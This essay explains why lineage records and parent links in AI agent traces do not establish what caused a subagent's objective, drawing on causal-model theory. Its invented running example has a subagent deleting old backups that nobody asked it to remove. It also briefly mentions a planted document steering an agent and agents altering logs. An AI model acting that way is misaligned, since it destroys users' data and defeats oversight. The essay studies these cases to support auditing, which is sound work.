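# Message Records and Causal Influence: What It Means to Say Where an AI Agent's Objective Came From

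## How a subagent gets its task, and the question of what caused its objective

When one AI agent hands work to another, the software around them normally keeps a log. A *lineage record* is a log of which messages, files and agents came before a given step or fed into it. It can show that a particular message reached the second agent just before that agent started work, but this doesn't establish that the message influenced the agent's aim. A message had *causal influence* on that aim if changing the message, while stated other factors stayed fixed, would have changed the aim. Someone investigating why an agent went wrong generally has the lineage record but wants to know about causal influence, and can easily mistake the first for the second.

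### Agents, contexts and traces

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. It works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The *context* is all the text the model can use when it produces its next output. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counts standing instructions, tool descriptions, outside data and message history as part of the context, so the request a person typed may be a small part of it.

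An agent, in the same guide's phrase, is a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a function, such as a web search or a command that lists the files in a folder, that the surrounding software runs whenever the model's output calls for it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, describes each round of the loop. The software assembles a context from the current state, and the model produces an output. The software then parses that output into an action, the environment returns an observation, and all of this goes into the state for the next round. The model therefore receives the agent's own earlier steps as text, just as it receives anything a person wrote.

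A run's *trace* is the record it leaves. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), includes in the trace instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, messages between agents, and final responses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also insist on distinguishing what happened in a run, what influenced its outcome, and what evidence supports that outcome. In their example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything.

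### What reaches a subagent

An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides up work and starts other agents, called *subagents*, to do parts of it. Engineers build systems this way partly to save room in the orchestrator's context. A subagent may go through tens of thousands of tokens of files and search results, but according to Anthropic it often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

The orchestrator starts a subagent with an ordinary tool call. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a system that creates subagents automatically, the call must include an instruction and the name of the model to run. The orchestrator can also add context distilled from earlier attempts and a list of permitted tools. The *task message* is the text the orchestrator uses to assign the work.

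The subagent does not see the conversation that led up to this message. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for writing formal mathematics in which each subagent runs in isolation, with only the instructions, notes, files and model that the orchestrator chose for it. If the user explained over twenty messages which data mattered most, and the orchestrator left that out, the subagent does not receive the explanation. The task message is also ordinary prose. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, describes the interface between the two agents as fundamentally a prompt, which the subagent interprets in light of its own persona and context. No typed contract limits the message to specific fields, such as a folder name and a date, so a request as loose as "sort this out" goes through without an error.

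The subagent receives more than the task message, though. According to Anthropic, a subagent in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, starts with the task message and a system prompt, which holds standing instructions for that type of subagent. It also loads the project's CLAUDE.md files, in which a team keeps notes and rules for agents, and a snapshot of the state of the code repository. Depending on the setup, it may also start with reusable instructions called skills and a list of other agents it can write to. According to Anthropic's developer guide, the prompt string is the only content the parent agent passes on, but the new context "isn't empty".

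A subagent can begin with a task message that the orchestrator wrote a second ago and another text that a colleague wrote last year with a different problem in mind. The orchestrator will usually have loaded the older text too, so it may have influenced the wording of the task message.

There are exceptions. A *fork* is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far, and two of Claude Code's built-in subagents skip the team's files to save time. Subagents can also start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. More layers create more chances to lose information. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that when one subagent's finding has to reach another through the orchestrator, critical details often drop out after several handoffs.

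In the developer kit for Claude Code, every message from inside a subagent's context carries a field named `parent_tool_use_id`, which ties it to the tool call that started the subagent. This *parent link* works well for finding out which call opened which context.

### Why the same context can give different results

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token with a pseudo-random number generator, adds it to the context and repeats. A token with score *s* usually gets a probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at temperature 0 the software takes the top one.

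In principle, an engineer can repeat a run exactly because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, the output is a deterministic function of the model's weights, the context, the decoding procedure, the numerical environment and the state of the random number generator. In practice, holding all of these fixed is hard. Setting a random seed does not stop a web page or a database row from changing between runs. A company that rents a model over the internet also does not control how the provider groups its requests with other people's, which can shift the scores slightly.

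Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents vary between runs. They collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks, with ten runs per task in each configuration. Runs still varied at temperature 0, but they diverged later. For one model, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56.

One pair of runs shows how a small difference in a model's reasoning can change the outcome. In both, the same model ran at temperature 0 and had the same task, to add a method to a class named Paginator. The first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning were identical. Then the model planned to search for the class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file whose location the model had assumed, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second,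 it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues counted solved tasks and did not classify the agents' aims. Still, if a chance difference in phrasing can lead to a different plan, it could presumably sometimes lead to a different aim. The aim in a single run would then be one draw from a range of aims that the same context could have produced. Determining how much a message matters therefore requires looking at rates over many runs, but an investigator of an incident has only one run.

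### Three things people call an objective

Much of the difficulty in saying where an objective came from lies in the word itself.

Sometimes people use "objective" to mean the *assigned text*, the words of the task message. This is the easiest to find because it is in the log. But a careful agent and a reckless one could interpret the same text as quite different tasks.

People may also mean the aim that the agent states or acts on in this particular run. Questions asked after an incident are usually about this aim, and the word *objective* is best kept for it. The evidence is in the agent's plans and tool calls, and to some extent in the model's internals. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of two to four small programming jobs and looked for an internal signal of the job it was about to start. They found one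 in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Three tokens before the code for a job began, a readout from these heads described the coming job correctly about 90% of the time. When the researchers planted the same signal in a run that used a different programming language, the model usually wrote the same operation in that language.

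The model kept recomputing the signal from the task text and the progress visible so far, rather than storing it. Partway through a list, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced what a wider set of 250 heads took in from the task description with input from another list that had a different next job, and the model switched to that job in about 94% of cases. Their evidence for how the model tracks progress is weaker, with the predicted switch in about 57% of cases against 3% for randomly chosen heads. The jobs were also small and spelled out in the prompt, which makes them very different from an aim that nobody wrote down. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that an objective is fixed once, at the handover. If the model keeps returning to the text, the text can keep influencing it for as long as it stays in the context.

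Finally, people may mean the aim that would explain the agent's behaviour across many varied situations. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term *behavioral objective* for the aim that a system's behaviour appears to optimise, and distinguished it from the aim the system uses to choose what to do. The term is so broad that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. An observer has to vary the situation to learn anything useful. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its record equally well until someone tests it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

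Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent had to cross a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent picked up the key in every run, because it needed the key to get through. The researchers then removed the door, which left the key useless, and the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that were not optimal, 75% went towards the key. The locked-door runs alone could not have shown whether the agent was using keys sensibly or was mildly drawn to them. Arghal and colleagues state that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to agents. This is most serious for the behavioural objective, because a single run gives so little evidence about it.

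### The backup example

The following case is invented, numbers included.

A user asks an orchestrator to reduce a company's storage bill. The orchestrator starts a subagent and tells it to find the cause of the high bill and "fix what you can". The subagent loads with the project files, including a note in which the team once wrote that old backups are usually the cause. The subagent adopts the objective of deleting old backups.

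Nobody asked the subagent to delete the backups. The user wanted a smaller bill and may want to keep them. The orchestrator's message does not mention backups, and the team's note contains a diagnosis but no instruction to delete anything. The assigned text is to find the cause and fix what can be fixed, while the objective in this run is to delete old backups. The behavioural objective is unknown. The subagent might cut whatever costs the most, or it might target whatever the team blamed in its notes. To tell these apart, someone would have to test it on an account where the backups were cheap and something else was expensive.

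In the log, the orchestrator's message stands as the parent of everything the subagent did. That entry is correct.

Suppose engineers rerun the subagent many times from its starting point, with the same model and storage account. They vary only whether the task message contains the phrase "fix what you can" and whether the team file is in the context. The table gives the share of reruns in which the subagent adopts the objective of deleting old backups.

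| | Without the team file | With the team file |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the phrase** | 5% | 20% |
| **With the phrase** | 20% | 80% |

The run that the user is upset about had both texts in its context. Under those conditions, 80% of reruns end in the same objective, and in the other 20% the subagent does something else. With neither text present, 5% of reruns still end in that objective. In those reruns, the objective must come from the rest of the context, such as what the subagent finds in the storage account, together with the *model dispositions*, the tendencies that training gave the model. The rate is the same with only the phrase as with only the file, and the two together raise it by far more than the sum of their separate effects.

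The parent link points to the message that contained the phrase. It does not show that the table gives exactly the same figures for the phrase and for a file that nobody sent during the run. What caused this subagent to set about deleting old backups on this occasion? And does that question have a single answer, given that a phrase, a file, the model's dispositions and a series of random draws all contributed to the result?

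## What a record of messages shows

The parent link in the backup example leaves out the team's file. Whether that is a fault depends on what a parent link means. Engineers had several definitions long before language-model agents existed, and a link guarantees much more under some of them than under others.

### What an arrow between two events means

The most modest is *happened before*. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), defined it for networks of computers, where no shared clock can always settle which of two events came first. Lamport treated each process as a sequence of events, some of which are the sending or receipt of a message, and gave three rules:

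1. If *a* and *b* belong to the same process and *a* comes earlier, *a* happened before *b*.
2. If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, *a* happened before *b*.
3. If *a* happened before *b* and *b* happened before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other.

Lamport writes that if event a happened before event b, it is "possible for event a to causally affect event b". Suppose the orchestrator took forty steps before starting the subagent, thirty of them about unrelated invoices. All forty happened before the subagent chose to delete backups, and the relation does not distinguish the ten that might have mattered from the other thirty. The relation is more informative when it does not hold, because an event that did not happen before the subagent's choice cannot have affected it through any message in the system.

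An investigator can learn even less from timestamps. With Lamport's clocks, if *a* happened before *b*, *a* gets the lower number. But a lower number doesn't show that *a* happened before *b*, because concurrent events get numbers too. Two neighbouring lines in a log sorted by time may come from agents that had no contact.

The parent links in modern traces come from software monitoring. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for traces. Its *Overview* defines a *span* as one operation, with a name, a start, a finish and the identifier of its parent span. A diagram there of spans and their parents is captioned "Causal relationships between Spans in a single Trace". OpenTracing, an older standard, also describes its child-to-parent references as modelling direct causal relationships.

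For ordinary software this is reasonable. When a shop's payment service calls a fraud checker, the checker runs because a line of code called it, and its own code determines what it does. A parent link to a subagent also explains why the subagent ran, but not why it took up this objective rather than another, because no line of code determined that. The single parent field also can't record other inputs. OpenTelemetry provides separate *links* for additional related spans, so software could record the step that loaded the team's file, but only if someone programmed it to.

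PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, has a richer vocabulary. Its graphs connect entities, such as files and messages, with activities, such as a subagent's run. An activity *used* an entity if it drew on that entity. One entity *was derived from* another if it is a transformed or updated version of the other, or was constructed based on it. A run can use a file and produce a plan without the plan being derived from the file.

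PROV also has a catch-all relation called *influence*, which means a capacity to affect something through use, derivation or one of several other routes. A recorder may therefore correctly enter that a file influenced a run merely because the run read it. Causal influence also requires that a change to the file would have changed the outcome.

Derivation comes closer, but someone has to decide when to record it. Software can check whether a number in a report is a copy of a number in a spreadsheet, but it has no comparable check for an aim that a model arrived at after reading thirty thousand tokens. Wang and colleagues handle a similar difficulty with evidence by marking a link as a candidate when content could have flowed from a document to a claim but nobody recorded that the document supports the claim. A candidate link represents only a possible contribution.

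### Cheney's tests for a provenance graph

*Provenance* is information about where a piece of data came from. In *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, Cheney (2010) objected that many provenance graphs had no exact meaning to check them against. Cheney was criticizing the Open Provenance Model, a forerunner of PROV. Its designers described the edges as causal relationships and gave rules for inferring new edges from old ones, but they didn't define what made a graph complete or an inference valid. Without those definitions, if two tools draw different graphs of the same run, nobody can show that either is wrong.

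Cheney's remedy is to read a graph as a small program in which each process node has a function that computes its output from its inputs. If *f* is the real process, *u* is the inputs it had on one run, and *G*ᵤ is the graph recorded on that run, we can feed other inputs *v* through the graph and compare its output, *G*ᵤ(*v*), with the real output, *f*(*v*).

At a minimum, each graph must recompute the result of its own run, so that *G*ᵤ(*u*) = *f*(*u*) for every *u*. Cheney calls this *pointwise approximation* and notes that it is satisfied by a trivial graph with a single result node that contains the answer and has no connection to any input.

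*Global approximation* requires *G*ᵤ(*v*) = *f*(*v*) for all *u* and *v*, so the graph from any one run must predict the result for every input. Sometimes no such graph exists. For example, if the nodes can only do arithmetic, no fixed graph can calculate factorials. A graph with a single node that means "apply *f*" meets the requirement but is unhelpful.

Most useful graphs lie between the two. Cheney compares methods of drawing them by *predictive power*, the set of pairs (*u*, *v*) for which the graph from *u* gives the right answer at *v*. One method has at least as much predictive power as another if its set includes the other's. Some methods can't be ranked against each other, because each succeeds on some pairs where the other fails.

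We can illustrate this with the backup example if we treat any deletion rate above half as "delete" and any other rate as "don't delete". The subagent then deletes backups only when both texts are present. Here are four graphs that someone might draw after the run with both texts.

| | Both texts | Phrase only | File only | Neither | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the subagent does** | delete | other | other | other | |
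| **No edges, answer written in** | delete | delete | delete | delete | 1 of 4 |
| **Edge from the phrase** | delete | delete | other | other | 3 of 4 |
| **Edge from the file** | delete | other | delete | other | 3 of 4 |
| **Edges from both, both needed** | delete | other | other | other | 4 of 4 |

All four graphs are right about the run that took place, so the log of that run is not enough to choose between them. The parent link corresponds to the graph with an edge from the phrase. A graph with an edge from the file would fit the run equally well, and would be wrong about a different input.

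An exact replay is therefore weak evidence about causes. An engineer who replays a run using the model's stored outputs will see the same steps, but only because those outputs were fixed in advance. The obvious way to get correct predictions for other contexts is to put the model itself at the node, which is "apply *f*". This lets engineers experiment, but it doesn't identify which text mattered.

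Cheney proposed using structural causal models, which have an equation for each variable, to define what the edges mean, but worked only with deterministic ones. A graph of an agent's run would have to predict rates.

### Why database lineage comes closer to causation

Cheney credits database researchers with going further than others in giving provenance an exact meaning. Their work concerns queries, which are precise requests for rows from tables. *WHY SO? or WHY NO?* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which one table holds news stories, each with a tag, and another holds a user's keywords. The query returns every story whose tag matches a keyword.

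One story in the user's feed announces a database conference in Indianapolis and has the tag "DB_conf". The *where-provenance* of its text is the cell the query copied it from. Its *why-provenance* is the sets of rows that are enough to produce the result. Here there is only one such set, containing the story's row and the keyword's row. *How-provenance* adds how the rows combine. In this case it shows that both rows were required together. If there were two independent ways to produce the same result, it would show them as alternatives.

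The user now asks why the feed has so many stories about Indianapolis. The keyword "DB_conf" accounts for three of the five stories, and two other keywords account for one each. Meliou and colleagues want a system to list the three keywords as causes, ranked by how much each contributes. Deleting "DB_conf" confirms the ranking, since only two stories remain.

For a query like this, lineage and causation are almost the same. The query is *monotone*, which means that adding a row may add results but never removes one. Suppose the database contains just enough rows to produce a result. Deleting any of them removes the result, so each row makes a difference in some circumstances.

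A row that belongs to no minimal sufficient set never makes a difference to the result. Whenever the result appears with that row present, a sufficient set without the row is also present, so deleting the row doesn't remove the result. Why-provenance, restricted to these minimal sets, therefore gives exactly the rows that could matter. It doesn't show which of them mattered in a particular case, because when two independent sets are each sufficient, deleting one changes nothing.

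A language model isn't monotone. Suppose someone adds the sentence "The auditors need every backup until March" to the subagent's context, and the deletion rate falls from 80% to 2% (another invented figure). The phrase and the file are both still there, but together they are no longer enough to make deletion likely.

Lineage then misleads in two ways. In the original run, the absence of the auditors' sentence made a difference, but a list of inputs doesn't show what was missing. In the rare runs where the subagent reads the sentence and deletes the backups anyway, the list includes the sentence as an input to the deletion, even though it made the deletion less likely.

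Database queries can have the same problem. A feed that shows matching stories unless the user has read them is no longer monotone, but an engineer can read that exception in the query, which isn't possible with a model's weights. Absences are also easier to explain in a database. Meliou and colleagues would attribute missing Indianapolis stories to the user's lack of the keyword "Indy_500", since adding it would raise the count from five to eight. A program can search a table of possible keywords, but there is no such table of the sentences that might have changed an agent's decision.

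### From the recorded parent to the cause

Someone who reads that message M is the parent of a subagent's run and concludes that M caused its objective is relying on more than the link. The inference needs all of these premises:

1. The log is accurate, so M really was the message in the call that started the run.
2. The subagent still had M's text in its context when it took up the objective.
3. With a different message in M's place and everything else fixed, the subagent would have been less likely to take up that objective.
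4. M made its contribution on this occasion, and does not merely tend to.
5. Nothing else has an equal claim to be the cause, including other texts and the model's dispositions.

An accurate log can show whether M started the run, and a complete one can show whether M was in the context. Agents can sometimes alter the log, so its accuracy needs checking. The remaining questions are about what would have happened otherwise or how to weigh several contributions, and a log of one run records neither. In the backup example, the phrase does have causal influence, but it is wrong to call the message "the cause" because removing the file has the same effect as removing the phrase.

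A link can exist without any influence on the objective. Suppose a subagent has standing instructions to delete backups older than ninety days on every run. The orchestrator asks it to find the cause of a high bill, and it deletes the backups, as it would have done after any message. Without the message there would have been no run, and so no objective, but the same would be true of any other message the orchestrator could have sent. Testing whether this message mattered therefore requires comparing it with another message that would also have started the subagent.

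Influence can also exist without a link, as it does with the team's file. In an example from Lamport, even a perfect log of the system would not show the influence. A person submits request A on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who submits request B on a different computer. Because the call happened outside the system, the system may give B the lower timestamp. An agent's log has the same gap if a colleague rewrites the project notes after a conversation in the corridor, and another if the orchestrator leaves a user's warning out of the task message.

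Links can also disappear, particularly if agents have to pass the lineage on themselves. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested chains of agents handing work to each other and counted lineage as complete only if every role in the chain reported it. In a comparison of chains of different depths, lineage was complete in 178 of 840 cases, about 21%.

### Identical logs, different delegations

Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that logs can be insufficient to answer even the simpler question of who delegated what. They define a *delegation* as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. One delegation can cover many separate runs, and an agent may work under several delegations at once.

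In one example, an agent reads a document, searches a sales channel in the chat program Slack, reads a second document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. The five actions happen close together, and each leaves its own trace. The log would be the same whether all five belonged to one delegation, the three document actions belonged to one and the two Slack actions to another, or each action had its own.

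The proof assumes that no field in the log depends on which delegation an action belongs to. Moving an action from one delegation to another then leaves the log unchanged, so the log cannot determine the assignment. The proof doesn't depend on Mishra and Sharad's six-event minimal counterexample, which doesn't work as printed because their two ways of grouping the events pick out the same three events. The result does rely heavily on the assumption about the log's fields. An investigator who can read the messages may often guess the assignment correctly, but has no guarantee.

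The remedy is to record the delegation as the action happens. Mishra and Sharad place a gateway between agents and their tools. The gateway gives each delegation an identifier tied to an authenticated person or service and attaches that identifier to every tool call. When an agent delegates further, the record links the new delegation to the original. If the identifier is missing, the gateway marks the action as unbound, so nobody has to guess whether the action fell outside any delegation or the data was lost.

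In simulations, Mishra and Sharad found that one delegation typically spread over many pieces of trace with no causal links between them. The median was 35 pieces in one workflow and 55 in another, but one in the third. They chose the settings to stress existing methods, so these figures are weak evidence of how often real companies face the problem. However, the results show why following parent links can miss most of what an agent did under one person's authority.

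With the new record, a company can find every file that agents touched under a given delegation, including files touched by subagents. Mishra and Sharad expressly exclude intent and cause from the record. If a malicious document steers an agent into an unwanted tool call, the record lists that call under the user's delegation, because the agent used that authority. They also describe an agent that starts by summarising quarterly sales, then reads a table of employee pay and shares the details with a broad Slack channel. The record shows that the agent's reach grew without any new grant of authority, but not whether the cause was a vague request, a planted instruction or the model's own judgement.

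The record does not include actions that bypass the gateway. In the backup example, it would show that the deletions took place under the user's request to cut the storage bill, but it would not help determine whether the agent's objective came from the phrase or the file.

### Standards for agent traces

Companies do not yet have a settled format even for the ordinary parts of an agent's trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating and invoking an agent, with the status "Development". Companies have to opt in to recording the system instructions and the messages given to the model. A trace can therefore follow the conventions and show that one agent invoked another without including any of the task message's text. Messages often contain private data, which is a good reason to leave them out, but without the text nobody can examine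 the message's influence.

OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to their own repository, according to its *Moved* notice. TrueFoundry, which sells software for routing requests to AI models, still described the new schema as unreleased in August 2026.

A more ambitious attempt stalled at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a session to form a working group on auditing agents. Kühlewind argued that existing logs, tracing systems and authorisation frameworks each capture part of what happens, but lack a shared way to connect a user's intent, the chain of delegation, the permissions in force and the resulting actions across organisations.

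The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July 2026, and no reason appears in the request's public history. In May, Thomas Fossati had remarked in the thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026) that the plan seemed to overlap a good deal with existing groups, but it is unclear whether this affected the decision. The IETF still took up the subject of agents at its July meeting, where three of the five exploratory sessions concerned communication and coordination between them (IETF, 2026).

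The work has continued without a group. In September, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) published a revised draft of *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* as individuals, with no formal standing. They propose separate records for conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission. Each record has a `parent_id` that refers to an earlier record. In their example of an action record, they describe the earlier record as the one that "motivated the action".

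That word is too strong. Elsewhere in the draft, the matching field for web requests identifies only the immediate predecessor, which software can fill in without any information about motives. An auditor who took the description literally would conclude that the parent was the cause just because of the field's name. Kühlewind and Birkholz do state that their architecture does not solve the alignment of the model behind the agent.

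### What a complete log can rule out

There is still a good argument for records. Apart from the model itself and the way the software runs it, anything that influenced the subagent must have done so through its context. If the software saved the entire context at each step, an investigator has every text from this run that could have directly affected the subagent, and can trace those texts back through the logged channels.

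A record of messages can rule out many possible sources of an agent's objective. A colleague's edit to a note an hour after the run ended did not contribute to the objective. Neither did a message sent to a different subagent, if nothing that depended on it reached the agent.

Records can also show where a request changed. Kühlewind and Birkholz imagine a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled, after three agents have passed the request along. If the first agent asked for a cheap fare and the second asked for business class, the messages show that the second agent changed the request, but that doesn't explain why it did so.

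The argument requires a log of every channel, which companies seldom have. Training is also a channel, and a log of the run doesn't include it. A model may associate high storage bills with old backups because of a text in its training data. Even a complete list of candidates can be very long, with no indication of which ones mattered, and it omits sentences whose absence made a difference. But a saved context also lets engineers rerun the subagent with one text changed, which is how the engineers in the backup example would have got their table.

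## When a message is an actual cause of an objective

The reruns in the backup example measured tendencies, but the upset user wants to know what caused the objective in one run. Smoking causes lung cancer, but a particular smoker's cancer may have come from asbestos. An *actual cause* is an event that caused a particular outcome on one occasion. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many definitions of actual cause, which disagree about situations agents can easily get into, such as when two texts in one context ask for the same thing.

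### The backup example as equations

Many of the definitions use *structural causal models*, in which each variable's equation gives its value in terms of the others. A small model of the backup example needs three variables, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *P*: the task message contains the phrase "fix what you can".
- *F*: the team's file is in the subagent's context.
- *D*: the subagent adopts the objective of deleting old backups.

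If we again count any deletion rate above half as "delete", the table of reruns reduces to one equation:

*D* = min(*P*, *F*)

Factors outside the model, such as the orchestrator's reasons for choosing its words, determine *P* and *F*. In the run that upset the user, all three variables were 1.

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. *P* and *F* determine *D*, but forcing the objective on the subagent by other means would not make the phrase appear in the message. An *intervention* sets one variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with a constant, leaves the other equations alone, and lets everything downstream follow. Engineers intervene on *P* when they delete the phrase from a saved message and run the subagent again. Searching old logs for runs without the phrase is not the same, because the orchestrator in those runs may have been working on a different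 kind of problem.

The equation leaves out the model's dispositions, the contents of the storage account and the random draws. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, treat such conditions as built into an equation. Their equation for a forest fire implies only that a dropped match would have started one in the conditions that actually held. Read this way, *D* = min(*P*, *F*) is a claim about this run, with its actual random draws. For now we can take it as true.

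### Where the but-for test works and where it fails

Courts often use the *but-for test*, which counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on a similar idea in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis held that an event E *causally depends* on an event C if E would occur if C did, and would not occur if C did not.

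In the model, setting either *P* or *F* to 0 makes *D* 0, so the phrase and the file both pass the test.

The example becomes a case of *overdetermination* if either text alone is enough. In this version, the task message contains an instruction for the subagent to delete backups older than ninety days, and the team's file contains the same order for every agent that works on the account. If *M* is the instruction in the message and *S* is the standing order in the file, then *D* = max(*M*, *S*). If either text had lacked the order, the subagent would still have deleted the backups because of the other. Neither text therefore passes the but-for test, although the subagent plainly did not invent the objective.

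The test also fails in cases of *preemption*, where one potential cause acts while another stands ready to replace it. Suppose the file contains no such order, but a scheduled job checks every evening whether anyone has told the subagent to delete old backups. If nobody has, the job sends the instruction itself. On this occasion the orchestrator sent it in the afternoon, so the job did nothing. Halpern and Hitchcock have a model of a poisoner with a second poisoner in reserve, which we can adapt. *M* now means that the orchestrator sends the instruction, *R* that the job is ready to send it, and *J* that the job does send it:

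*J* = (1 − *M*) × *R*

*D* = max(*M*, *J*)

The actual values are *M* = 1, *R* = 1, *J* = 0 and *D* = 1. If *M* had been 0, the job would have acted instead and *D* would still have been 1, so the message fails the test even though it was the only instruction the subagent received.

*Causation As Influence* (Lewis, 2000) treats preemption as a more serious problem than ties. When two candidates are exactly tied, people aren't sure whether to call both of them causes or neither, so Lewis did not use ties to test theories. In preemption, people are sure which candidate is the cause, so it counts against a theory if it implies otherwise.

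### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's solution is to apply the but-for test while holding some other variables fixed. The hard part is deciding which values those variables may have. Halpern and Pearl published two versions of their definition before Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a simpler one. Under this definition, *X* = *x*, where *X* can be one variable or several, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

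1. **AC1.** *X* really had the value *x*, and the outcome really occurred.
2. **AC2(aᵐ).** There is another value *x*′ and a set *W* of other variables such that, if *X* had been *x*′ while everything in *W* kept its actual value, the outcome would not have occurred.
3. **AC3.** No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

The set *W* can be empty, in which case AC2(aᵐ) is the ordinary but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, if sending the instruction was a cause, sending the instruction and wishing the subagent good luck would also be a cause.

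In the preemption case, we hold *J* at its actual value of 0 and set *M* to 0. Then nobody sends the instruction and *D* is 0, so the message is an actual cause. The readiness of the scheduled job is not an actual cause, because setting *R* to 0 leaves the orchestrator's message in place and *D* at 1. Holding *M* fixed doesn't remove the message, since its actual value is 1.

The result is different under overdetermination. If we set only *M* or only *S* to 0, *D* stays at 1, whether or not we hold the other variable at its actual value. If we set both to 0, *D* becomes 0. The actual cause is therefore the pair, and each instruction is only *part of a cause*.

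The version that Halpern and Pearl published in 2005 allows the variables in *W* to take values they did not have. If we imagine the file without its order, the message alone decides whether the subagent deletes the backups, so the message is a cause by itself. The file is also a cause by the same reasoning. A further condition prevents the definition from counting too many things as causes. Once *X* is back at its actual value, the outcome must still occur, even if only some of the variables in *W* take their imagined values and any of the remaining variables return to their actual ones. This condition excludes the scheduled job's readiness as a cause. If we suppose that the orchestrator sent no message but keep the actual fact that the job sent nothing, *D* is 0 even with the job ready.

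The disagreement over ties matters in practice because the modified version distinguishes two situations that need different fixes. When the subagent needs both texts to adopt the objective, each is a cause, and the team can prevent a repeat by removing either one. When either text is enough, only the pair is a cause, and the team has to remove both. The 2005 version calls each text a cause in both situations. Halpern also notes that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in the modified version. Someone who blames the message in the overdetermined case is therefore partly right, but has named only half of the cause.

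### Why a chain of links is not a chain of causes

Causation is not always transitive, even though ancestry in a log is. If one message is an ancestor of a second, and the second is an ancestor of a third, then the first is also an ancestor of the third, as with Lamport's *happened before* relation.

Suppose a user asks the orchestrator to be polite to other agents, and the orchestrator therefore begins its task message with "please". The request caused the message's polite wording. The message caused the subagent to adopt the objective of deleting backups, since a message about something else would have led to a different objective. But the request did not cause the subagent to adopt that objective, because it changed only how the message was worded, and the objective depended on what the message was about.

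*Causation and the Price of Transitivity* (Hall, 2000) gives a better-known counterexample. In Halpern's retelling, an engineer flips a railway switch, and an approaching train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives just as it would have anyway. The flip caused the train to take the right-hand track, and the train arrived by that track, but it seems wrong to say that the flip caused the arrival.

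A message can act as this kind of switch. Suppose that either a billing dashboard or a storage inventory would lead the subagent to the old backups, and the orchestrator tells it to begin with the dashboard. The subagent opens the dashboard, sees the backups and decides to delete them. It would have reached the same objective if the orchestrator had told it to begin with the inventory. The log shows each step from the message through the dashboard to the objective, but the message changed only how the subagent found the backups.

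Under the modified definition, whether this message is a cause depends on how we describe the route. If one variable records which page the subagent reads, the message is not a cause, because *D* is 1 for either page. If each page has its own yes-or-no variable, the message is a cause. We hold "reads the inventory" at its actual value of 0 and change the message so that it points to the inventory. The subagent then reads neither page and never finds the backups. Halpern responds that we can discount this imagined run as abnormal, because in it the subagent fails to read the page the message sent it to.

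Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, consider the verdict a defect in the definition. They start from Hall's distinction in *Two Concepts of Causation* between *dependence*, where the effect would not have occurred without the cause, and *production*, where the cause helps bring the effect about. Under their definition, something is a cause only if every intermediate step on some path from it to the outcome is also a cause. An investigator may hold a variable at a chosen value only if changing the candidate cause would not have changed that variable. Changing the message changes which page the subagent reads, so neither page variable can be held fixed, and the message is not a cause.

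A drawback of the restriction is that its verdict can depend on how much detail the model includes. If an engineer treats the scheduled job's readiness as a fixed background condition and drops *R* from the model, then *J* = 1 − *M*, and *D* = max(*M*, *J*) has the same structure as the case of the two pages. Lee and Bareinboim accept that the orchestrator's message is then not a cause either, and that the modeller must add detail to get the other verdict. This is hard to accept when the message was the only instruction the subagent received. The two cases probably feel different because one message contained the objective and the other contained only a reading order, and the equations don't represent what a message is about.

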